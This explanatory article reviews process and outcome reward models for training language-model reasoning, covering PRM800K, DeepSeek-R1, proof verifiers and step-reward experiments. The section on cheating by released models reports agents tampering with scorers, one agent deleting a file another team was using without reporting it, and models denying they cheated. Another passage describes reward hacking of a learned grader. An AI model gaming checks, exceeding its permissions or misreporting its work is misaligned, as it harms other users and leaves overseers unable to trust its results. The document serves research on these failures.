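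The experiment supports the view that step-level and outcome supervision tied on grade-school problems because of the scale of the supervision. Its curves show that a small amount of step-level supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made.

The team used the same setup to estimate how much the choice of solutions had contributed. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the team built training sets in which 80 percent of the solutions were the wrong-answer ones it rated most convincing. From the slopes of the fitted lines, they estimated that this *active learning* made step labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient as it was with random solutions. The largest such set fell somewhat below the trend, and retraining the selecting model along the way made the process unstable and did not improve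 results. If the factor of 2.6 also held for the large models, PRM800K would be equivalent to about 195,000 random solutions, only a sixth of the number the ORM was trained on. Active learning probably contributed to the 5.8 points, but the PRM had no overall advantage in data.

### What the negative tax refers to

The phrase comes from *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper. According to the announcement, rewarding correct steps has "a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", but nobody knows how broadly the results will generalize beyond mathematics.

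The claim is correct for selecting answers to MATH problems. But measuring an alignment tax in capability requires comparing a policy trained by the safer method with one trained on outcomes, and this experiment has neither. The announcement opens by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds like reinforcement learning on a solver. The paper, however, states that the team did not try to improve the generator with reinforcement learning and that doing so would be a natural next step.

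The difference could easily change the result, because a reward model can select solutions well and still be a poor training signal. When a PRM ranks finished solutions, it is exposed only to the mistakes that the generator happens to make. A policy trained against the PRM would shift towards whatever the PRM scores highly, including mistakes it doesn't detect.

The evidence for the safety half of the claim is just as indirect. OpenAI argued that step-level supervision trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse, but it did not train a solver with step-level supervision in this experiment. It also graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers and did not measure trace error, so the results don't show whether the PRM chose better-reasoned solutions than the ORM.

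The PRM also took much more human labelling. The ORM needed only an answer key, whereas people had to make 800,000 judgements for the PRM, which is about 3,300 hours of work at an assumed 15 seconds each. Lightman and colleagues argue that the workload would be similar in a field without an answer key, because a person who checks a whole solution has to look for its first mistake anyway. That seems right for proofs or legal arguments, but MATH, where they measured the benefit, has an answer key. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that PRMs take several times as much labelling work as ORMs, since solutions in two common test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps. In Leike's terms, this extra work is a development tax, which the PRM incurred even though its performance tax was negative.

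### Cheaper labels and a stronger baseline

Much of the later work has tried to replace human labellers, usually by judging each step from sampled continuations, as the DeepSeekMath team did. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared labels from this method with labels from a language model acting as judge and with the human labels in PRM800K. Their version of the continuation method counted a step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. They trained PRMs with 7 billion parameters and tested how well they chose the best of eight solutions and how well they found the first wrong step on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with human error labels. The ProcessBench score is an F1 that combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions.

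| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8, mean of seven tests (%) | Finding the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| No PRM, majority vote | none | 66.2 | not applicable |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to continuations measuring whether the generator is likely to succeed from a step, which is a forecast of the outcome. Best-of-N counts only final answers, so it rewards a good forecast and can penalize a PRM for rejecting a right answer with a faulty derivation. On solutions of that kind, the PRM trained on human labels found the error 38.2 percent of the time, while one trained on an older set of automatic labels found it 3.8 percent of the time. Four public PRMs worked much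 like ORMs, giving their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of the solutions they selected.

None of the PRMs in the table beat majority voting, whereas OpenAI's PRM had beaten it by 8.6 points. One likely reason is the generator that Zhang and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which gets 87.1 percent on MATH by a vote over eight attempts and so leaves a PRM little room for improvement. A PRM trained on PRM800K has also learned from a different model's mistakes. The PRMs in the table also had only eight attempts to choose from, while OpenAI's had 1,860.

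Zhang and colleagues brought the PRM back ahead of the vote by keeping only solutions where the judge and the sampled continuations agreed on the first error, about 40 percent of the data. The resulting 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 69.3 percent in best-of-8, compared with 68.9 for an ORM of the same size. With 64 solutions and a different set of six tests, the ORM led 60.5 to 59.2. That lead came from AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems, where the ORM got 11 right and the PRM 7. On the other five tests, the PRM led 66.3 to 65.3.

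On the 500 MATH problems OpenAI held out, the PRM got 87.8 percent and the ORM 82.0, which happens to be the same 5.8-point gap as in 2023. The original result therefore holds with other models on the original test set but mostly disappears on broader tests. The Qwen team did not train their ORM and PRM on matched data, so neither figure is a controlled estimate.

Human step labels no longer seem necessary for selection. *SCAN* (2025) trained a PRM on 101,000 samples with automatic labels, after cleaning errors out of them. Its best-of-8 average on four mathematics tests was 69.1 percent, compared with 69.3 for a PRM trained on the human-labeled PRM800K and 68.7 for majority voting. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combined step and outcome supervision and slightly outperformed the Qwen team's PRM, which had many more step labels.

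Majority voting is hard to beat because it takes almost no extra computation and works very well when most attempts are right. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), voting chose correctly on 99.7 percent of the grade-school problems where correct attempts were in the majority, compared with 92.7 percent for a learned verifier. Where correct attempts were in the minority, voting did no better than picking at random, and a verifier was most useful. It makes sense to use each method where it is strong, and *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) describes a system that accepts a clear majority and otherwise uses the PRM to choose. On MATH with 128 samples, the paper's methods did better than voting or the PRM alone. OpenAI's team had found no noticeable gain from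 weighting votes by PRM score. Another option is to poll different models, which are less likely to share a mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that choosing answers by agreement between models can work better than using a PRM.

A *generative verifier* writes out a check of a solution before giving a verdict. This tends to be more accurate than producing a score directly, but it uses compute that could have been used for more attempts. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared the two uses of compute on MATH with an 8-billion-parameter model. It found that generative verification needed 8 times as much compute to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8 percent.

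### Outside mathematics

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the PRM's advantage extends to other subjects. Under a common protocol, they trained an ORM and a PRM that output scores directly, and a generative version of each. In mathematics, using PRM800K's human labels, the direct PRM beat the direct ORM, as it had for OpenAI. Both generative models beat the direct PRM, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that includes law and health, the direct ORM and PRM performed about equally. The generative PRM fell behind, and the generative ORM was the best overall.

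Part of the reason is that a PRM has to judge every step, so a longer solution gives it more chances to reject a sound step. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound steps, it accepts a sound solution with 5 steps 90 percent of the time and one with 50 steps only 36 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for the logarithm of the product of step scores. That logarithm is a sum, so if each of T steps contributes an independent error with variance σ², the total error has variance Tσ². Their theorem allows for some correlation between neighbouring steps, and the squared error still grows at least in proportion to T, while an ORM's error has a bound that does not depend on length.

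Solutions that recover from a mistake cause a related problem. Like OpenAI's, these PRMs learn only from labels up to the first error, so they tend to give everything after it a low score. In ProcessBench, 15.3 percent of solutions contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer, and the PRMs were especially bad at predicting the outcome of these. A developer who wants sound reasoning might want some of them rejected, but a model shouldn't be penalized for noticing and correcting its own mistake.

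The labels also differed between subjects. Those outside mathematics came from a language model, and the direct PRM did much worse when Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of PRM800K's labels. Their result therefore shows that the advantage disappears with the labels developers can currently afford in those fields, but it doesn't settle how a PRM would do with careful labels from lawyers or doctors. Zheng and colleagues likewise rate ORMs as better at generalizing, since a step has to be defined differently in a derivation than in a program.

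The survey considers PRMs better than ORMs at guiding a search while a solution is still being written, because ORMs learn to judge finished solutions. The Qwen team's results do not support so strong a claim. Using their 72-billion-parameter PRM to choose among eight candidates for each step gave an average of 66.6 percent, while using the ORM to choose among eight complete solutions from the same generator gave 66.5 percent.

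### MATH after 2025

MATH is now close to solved. The best model listed in Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) solves 96.4 percent of the 500 problems with one attempt at each, 18 points more than OpenAI's PRM achieved by choosing among 1,860 answers per problem. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models and warns that models may have seen the public problems in training. Whether or not they have, a better selector could help on only about 18 remaining problems.

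Harder contests leave more room for improvement, but PRMs have performed poorly on them when paired with reasoning models. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the Qwen team's largest PRM by using it to choose among 8 to 64 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning without step labels. On three sets of contest problems from 2024 and 2025, the PRM often did worse than majority voting.

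The two models were also better than the PRM at judging steps. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B 83.7 at finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions, while the PRM scored 78.3. The comparison did not hold compute equal, because the models could reason at length before judging a solution and the PRM scores it in a single pass. The models' scores rose when they ranked their own solutions, particularly with larger pools of solutions. On the hardest problems, though, fewer than one in ten of the solutions they approved were correct.

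## Reasoning models trained on final answers

The PRM results of 2023 seemed to favour rewarding good steps, but DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-documented reasoning models since then, took the opposite approach. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the model in January 2025, and *Nature* published the paper on its training that September. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, was rewarded for correct final answers and for following a required layout, with no constraint on the reasoning in between. The second, R1, went through further stages to make its reasoning readable and its answers useful outside mathematics and programming.

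### Training R1-Zero

The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked solutions. They used a template to prompt the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program then gave rewards for correct answers and for following this layout, with equal weight. To check correctness, it compared math answers with a reference and ran code against test cases.

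The team used GRPO, with 32 questions per training step and 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts. Training took 101,000 GPU hours, or about $202,000 at the team's assumed rental price, not counting the cost of pretraining the base model.

On AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, average single-attempt accuracy rose during training from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. Majority voting raised it to 86.7 percent. On MATH, most of the improvement came from hard problems, with accuracy on the most difficult of the five levels rising from about 55 to 90 percent.

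The chains of thought also grew much longer. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent over the run, and most of the rise in "wait" came after step 8,000. The model got no direct reward for checking its work, but it is more likely to reach the right answer when it corrects a mistake, so rewarding right answers also reinforces the correction.

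Some of this behaviour may have come from the pretraining data. Guo and colleagues found that its web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek-V3-Base could have picked up reasoning habits from them. To check, they ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 percent for the standard instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, held after Qwen2-Math-7B's release, it scored 18.1 percent against 4.6. Outcome training therefore improved reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model, though the result was far below R1-Zero's.

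The strength of the starting model matters because outcome training can only reinforce successes that already occur. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no correct one 85 percent of the time, and the accuracy reward provides no training signal. At a success rate of 15.6 percent, only 7 percent of groups contain no correct attempt. The team saw no meaningful gains on AIME in early runs on other models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and saw substantial gains only from 32 billion parameters upwards.

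### Abilities outside the reward

DeepSeek-V3 has the same base model as R1-Zero but went through conventional post-training and usually answers without a long chain of thought. The table compares it with R1-Zero and with the stages of R1. R1's training began with a "cold start", in which the model learned to imitate a few thousand cleaned-up chains of thought.

| Test (%) | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | After first RL stage | After second imitation stage | Final R1 |
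|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
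| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero scored far higher than V3 on problems with checkable answers, but far lower on following instructions and editing code. On instruction following, it scored below even its base model's 58.6. The reward measured neither skill, so training did not penalize the model for losing either.

R1-Zero scored 38.7 points higher than V3 on AIME, but the comparison was not controlled, so the gap doesn't measure how much capability is lost through step-level or short-horizon training. Although the two models share a base, their training differed in data, compute and the length of the answers it encouraged. Much of the gap probably comes from R1-Zero generating thousands of tokens of reasoning, which a model trained on steps could also do.

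### Why DeepSeek did without step rewards

Guo and colleagues list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. They object that general reasoning has no obvious division into steps, and that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Judging a partial answer is harder still in long chains of thought, where a model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. They give this as a reason GRPO does without a second network that predicts the final reward from a partial answer, but it applies equally to a PRM.

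The team also expected a policy trained against a PRM to exploit its errors, which would force them to keep retraining the PRM, using more compute and complicating the training process. They accepted that PRMs are good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but concluded that the benefit during large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation.

That conclusion refers to their own experiments, but they give no scores for them. They also report no run in which a copy of the same model learned from step rewards with the same data and compute, and they don't claim that the approach can't work. The decision is therefore evidence of what a strong team expected to be worthwhile. The expected drawbacks included labelling, retraining and added complexity as well as any loss in score, so a PRM would still have been the worse choice if it had matched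 outcome training on accuracy.

For reasoning tasks, the team rejected all learned reward models, including ORMs, and used rules instead. A rule that compares an answer with a reference is very hard to exploit, but no comparable rule exists for judging a line of reasoning. In choosing outcomes over steps, the team therefore also chose a reliable checker over a learned one, so their decision doesn't show how the two targets would compare with equally reliable graders.

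The team documented one case of reward hacking, in a later stage of R1's training. To reward general helpfulness, they used a model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to predict which one a judge would prefer. As training continued, this reward rose while the score on Codeforces programming problems fell. They responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. The reward model scored only the final summary of each response, so the case confirms that policies can exploit learned graders but is not evidence that step graders are especially vulnerable.

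Guo and colleagues also had a more theoretical reason for not constraining the reasoning. They suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, partly because written solutions tend to omit the reflection and checking behind them. Results from R1's training stages give this some support. After the model imitated cleaned-up chains, its AIME score dropped to 59.0 percent. Even the final R1 remained 9.3 points behind R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points behind on graduate-level science, but it was 15.9 points ahead on programming problems. The two models also went through different amounts and kinds of training, and the team attributed the early drop to the small number of cold-start examples. The evidence is too confounded to show that human reasoning patterns limited the model.

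The objection is stronger against imitation than against step-level supervision, because a model that copies human solutions learns the human method, while a labeller can approve an unfamiliar step if it is correct. Step-level supervision still has a problem when the labeller can't follow a correct step, which is more likely as models become more capable than the people who grade them.

### The price of readable reasoning

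R1-Zero's chains of thought were often hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, Guo and colleagues collected chains from R1-Zero that led to correct answers. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, and a language model used those as examples for rewriting the rest. After training the base model to imitate them, the team added a *language-consistency reward* during reinforcement learning:

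$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek tested the effect of a reward for using the right language by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model had already learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs. The share of text in the right language gradually fell without the reward and remained stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both cases, but programming scores were slightly lower with the reward.

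This is the only experiment in the paper that measures how much capability a model loses when its reasoning is constrained, compared with outcome training of the same model. The loss was close to zero in mathematics and small in programming. But the experiment used a small model that had already learned from relatively clean text, so the result may not apply to a model like R1-Zero, whose reasoning developed without such examples.

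GRPO's normalization may help explain why the language reward reduced performance so little. Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy problem are correct, half of them entirely in English and half 96 percent in English. Their rewards differ by only 0.04, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the first half an advantage of +1 and the second half −1. When half the attempts are wrong, the accuracy reward varies much more than the language reward and determines nearly all of the advantage. The language reward therefore has the most influence on problems the model already solves reliably and little on those where its answers are still uncertain. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

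A chain of thought written entirely in English can still contain false steps or leave out the real reason for an answer. The reward makes a chain easier for a person to inspect, which helps with oversight, but the experiment does not measure how much capability would be lost by making the reasoning correct or honest.

R1's training included one reward for the content of its reasoning, which graded harmlessness but not whether the steps were correct. The harmlessness reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored the chain of thought as well as the answer. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, because the team wanted to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

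### Rewards in later models

Outcome rewards spread widely after R1. *PaperGym* (2026), a study of training models to write research plans, calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the dominant way of training models to reason after pretraining. Verifiable rewards are rewards that a program can check.

DeepSeek's recipe has since become more mixed. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, the team trained a separate specialist for each domain, first on examples and then with GRPO. They still used rules or test cases to score tasks that are easy to check. For harder tasks, they wrote *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a good response, and used the policy itself as a generative reward model to apply them to its own attempts. They trained the policy to judge as well as to solve. Length penalties varied by reasoning mode. Finally, the team merged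 the specialists' abilities into one model through *on-policy distillation*, in which a model writes its own attempts and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token.

The reward for a DeepSeek-V4 specialist could therefore come from a final answer, a judgement of the whole attempt, or both, depending on the task. This departs from R1's rule-based rewards for reasoning and brings back the risk that led DeepSeek to avoid learned reward models. *PaperGym* warns that a policy trained on rubric scores can exploit whatever the judge misses. Using one network as both policy and judge could increase that risk, since the judge may miss the same flaws as the policy, although the DeepSeek team reports that its scoring was highly robust.

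A software agent's patch can pass its tests even if the agent worked carelessly or wastefully, so developers want more than a final check. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a rubric-based judge to help choose which of the agents' attempts to keep as training examples. This encouraged the desired patterns of work, reduced undesirable ones and improved results on the test set. The judge only had to check the work, so it did not need to be an expert programmer. The experiment used filtered sampling and left the use of these judgements as direct rewards to later work.

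DeepSeek's reports show that a company can move from rule-based outcome rewards towards judging whole attempts without returning to labels for each step. They don't establish how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google divide their rewards between outcomes and reasoning.

### Grading proofs

The clearest return to judging reasoning came in mathematics. Guo and colleagues had excluded proofs from R1's training because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. Ten months after R1's release, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) took up the same problem. It reported that models trained on final answers had nearly reached the maximum score on contests such as AIME but still often wrote invalid proofs and tended to accept other invalid proofs as correct.

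Their solution was to train a *verifier*, a model that lists the problems in a proof and then gives it a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, drawn from a pool of 17,503 competition problems, and the verifier's reward depended on how close it came to their scores:

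$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's. Under this reward, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons and still receive full marks. The team therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the problems the verifier reported were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in the accuracy of its scores. The true improvement could be smaller, because the meta-verifier that produced these ratings was also used to reward the verifier in training.

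The model that writes the proofs, the *generator*, must also assess its own work. When a proof follows the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof and R_Z measures the quality of the self-assessment. R_Z is high only if the generator predicts the verifier's score and gives good reasons for it. With full marks for those reasons, the rewards are:

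| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that fails to prove a theorem gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success. If only final answers were rewarded, a confident wrong answer and a report of failure would both get no reward.

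The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the scores are independent of the verifier used to train the model. The scores also depended on a large search, in which the system began each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues also found that the model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in single attempts at 91 other problems, but their own verifier graded those proofs and may have favoured the model trained to score well on it.

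DeepSeekMath-V2 suggests that some of the R1 paper's objections to PRMs describe extra work that a team can choose to take on. The team graded whole proofs, so it didn't have to define a step. It retrained the verifier as the generator improved, which Guo and colleagues had considered too burdensome, and kept the human work manageable by automating the labeling in the last two rounds. The system analyzed each new proof many times and kept a low score only when meta-verification confirmed the problems found. If it confirmed none, the system labeled the proof correct.

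Proofs often have no final answer to check, so the experiment had no arm trained on final answers and does not measure a loss in capability. It does show that rewarding the quality of reasoning can produce very strong results with enough computation. But the verifier gives one score to the whole proof, so a good opening is still penalized when the proof fails. To measure the effect of feedback on individual steps, researchers have to add step rewards to otherwise identical reinforcement learning runs.

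### Cheating by released models

An agent with files and tools has more ways to pass a check without doing the task than a model answering a competition question. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The figures below for the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

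| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating, mean of 25 scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

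*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Some of these failures may have more to do with carelessness than with exploiting a score.

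The differences are far too large to be noise, but they don't isolate the effect of the training target. Gray Swan tested finished products, which differ in size, pretraining data, safety training and how carefully their developers closed loopholes in training tasks. Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. If all these developers rely heavily on outcome rewards, as seems likely, the low rates at the top of the table show that outcome training doesn't have to produce a model that cheats often. They don't show how much cheating the developers would have had to remove, or whether a model trained on steps would have cheated even less.

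Cheating rates also change a great deal without further training. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs under the baseline instructions. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure reduced this to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more after prompts of this kind. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would count. The rate was 94 percent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

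Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that most studies rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and both can be unreliable. He instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Asking the models whether they cheated is also unreliable. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

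Cheating can distort the scores that researchers use to measure a capability cost. In Kouremetis's baseline condition, models passed an average of 41.5 percent of tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. To learn whether the training target affects how much cheating inflates a pass rate, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different targets, give them the same tasks and prompts, and check every pass for cheating.

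## Step rewards inside reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's team decided against PRMs for R1 but didn't publish scores from the runs behind that decision. Other teams have since trained copies of the same model with and without step rewards and reported the results. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that PRMs are often better than ORMs at selecting answers, but that in reinforcement learning outcome rewards can do better and policies may exploit a PRM severely. Later experiments are more favourable to step rewards, but most of them add step rewards to an answer reward, and very few drop the answer reward.

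### Where a step reward comes from

*Attention as a Compass* (2025), which trains reasoning models on step rewards, sorts earlier work by technique: process reward models (PRMs) that output a score, PRMs that write a judgement first, rewards computed from a model's own probabilities, and estimates from sampled completions. Whether step rewards reduce capability depends more on where their information comes from than on the technique.

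Some step rewards are judgements of whether a step is good, made by a person, by a language model or by comparison with a reference solution. Training moves the policy towards that standard of good work. This is close to imitation, although the policy still writes its own attempts.

Other step labels come from sampled completions. Suppose a model completes a partial solution eight times and reaches the right answer six times. It then adds one more line to the partial solution, and only three of eight completions from there reach the right answer. The line has lowered the estimated chance of success from 0.75 to 0.375. This estimate depends only on final answers, and Liu and colleagues call it a "value" label, as opposed to a "correctness" label.

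A third kind compares the probabilities that two models give to the same action. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model on pairs of episodes, one successful and one failed, so that it gives more probability to the successful one. The reward for the action at turn t is then

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid \text{history})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid \text{history})}$$

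where π_φ is the second model, π_old is the policy before its latest update, and β is a scaling constant. With their β of 0.05, an action that the second model considers twice as likely as the policy did earns 0.035, and one it considers half as likely loses 0.035. Everything the second model knows about good actions beyond its starting point comes from which episodes succeeded.

Step rewards computed from completions or from probability ratios are therefore still derived from outcomes. They show which steps in an attempt raised or lowered the policy's chance of success. An experiment with these rewards tests whether assigning credit to individual steps improves outcome training, but it can't show what happens when a developer stops training on outcomes.

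The comparison in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) belongs to this group because its step labels came from sampled completions. The team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, scoring either the whole solution or each step, and the version with step scores did better on GSM8K and MATH. This was an early sign that scoring each step can help, but both versions used scores from a learned reward model rather than the plain answer check that later became standard.

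### Matching a written solution

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained five copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 494 million parameters, on GSM8K using GRPO with five attempts per problem. The copies differ only in how much weight the step reward and the answer reward get, and one copy was trained on the step reward alone. GSM8K's written solutions show every calculation, so a program can compare the model's intermediate results with them. The step reward is the share of the model's steps that match, with a penalty if a solution has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the written one. The answer reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

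| Weight on steps / on the answer | Right answers, 1,319 problems (%) | Valid traces, 45 problems (%) | Steps beyond the written solution, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 63.7 | 22 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 61.1 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 57.4 | not reported | not reported |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 49.3 | not reported | not reported |
| 0 / 1 | 53.8 | 40 | 3.6 |

Step rewards raised the final-answer score by 10 points, a negative alignment tax. The gap is about five standard errors, so the choice of test problems can't explain it. But each figure comes from a single training run, and nobody knows how much a second run would differ. This matters most for the copy with a 10 percent weight on steps, which scored 4.5 points lower than the copy with none. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted. However, the difference is only a little over two standard errors, even before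 allowing for variation between runs, so it may be due to chance.

The reasoning got worse even though the answers improved. A trace counts as valid if it contains no contradictions or unsupported jumps. Only 10 of the 45 traces from the step-only copy were valid, compared with 18 for the answer-only copy and 27 for the copy with a 90 percent weight on steps. According to the paper's abstract, step-only training produces more valid steps and solutions closer in length to the written ones, but the paper's results show the opposite on both counts. On these 45 problems, 64 percent of the step-only copy's steps matched the written solutions, compared with 77 percent for the answer-only copy. With so few problems, the difference between 10 and 18 valid traces could be chance, though the difference between 10 and 27 probably isn't.

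Matching written steps is close to imitation, as the problem about Beth's cookies shows. The written solution calculates 8 dozen, then 96 cookies, then 6 per person. A model could also calculate that each batch has 24 cookies, that each person gets 1.5 cookies per batch, and that four batches give each person 6. Every step is correct, but only the last number appears in the written solution, so the step reward is one third. The model earns the full step reward by solving the problem the way the written solution does.

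The two copies also learned from different amounts of information. The answer-only copy had one checked number per problem, while the step-only copy had all of the intermediate ones. In most GSM8K solutions the last calculation gives the final answer, so the "step-only" reward also partly rewards the final answer. A better baseline would be trained first to imitate the same written solutions and then on answers.

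Step scores are especially useful for a model this small. When all five attempts at a problem fail, an answer reward provides no signal, but the share of steps that match the reference still ranks the failures. Stronger models rarely fail every attempt at school arithmetic, so they benefit less from partial credit, while the reward still penalizes correct solutions that differ from the reference. The experiment shows that rewarding reference steps can help a weak model learn, but not whether it would raise or lower the capability of a stronger one.

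The comparison changed only the source of the grade, not the training horizon. The program condensed the matches into one number per solution, and GRPO applied that number to every token.

### Adding a PRM to the answer reward

When no written solution is available, a PRM can grade the steps instead. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, used one with 7 billion parameters from the Qwen team to train policies with 1.5 and 7 billion. Their method cuts each solution into segments and gives every token in a segment the advantage

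$$A_t = \frac{s_t - 0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar{R})$$

where s_t is the PRM's score for the segment, between 0 and 1, and R is the answer reward, with its group average subtracted. The constants are the mean and standard deviation of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose right answers earn +1, wrong ones −1, and half the group is right. A segment with a score of 0.9 in a wrong solution gets 1.38 − 1 = +0.38, so training encourages it, whereas GRPO would have discouraged the whole solution.

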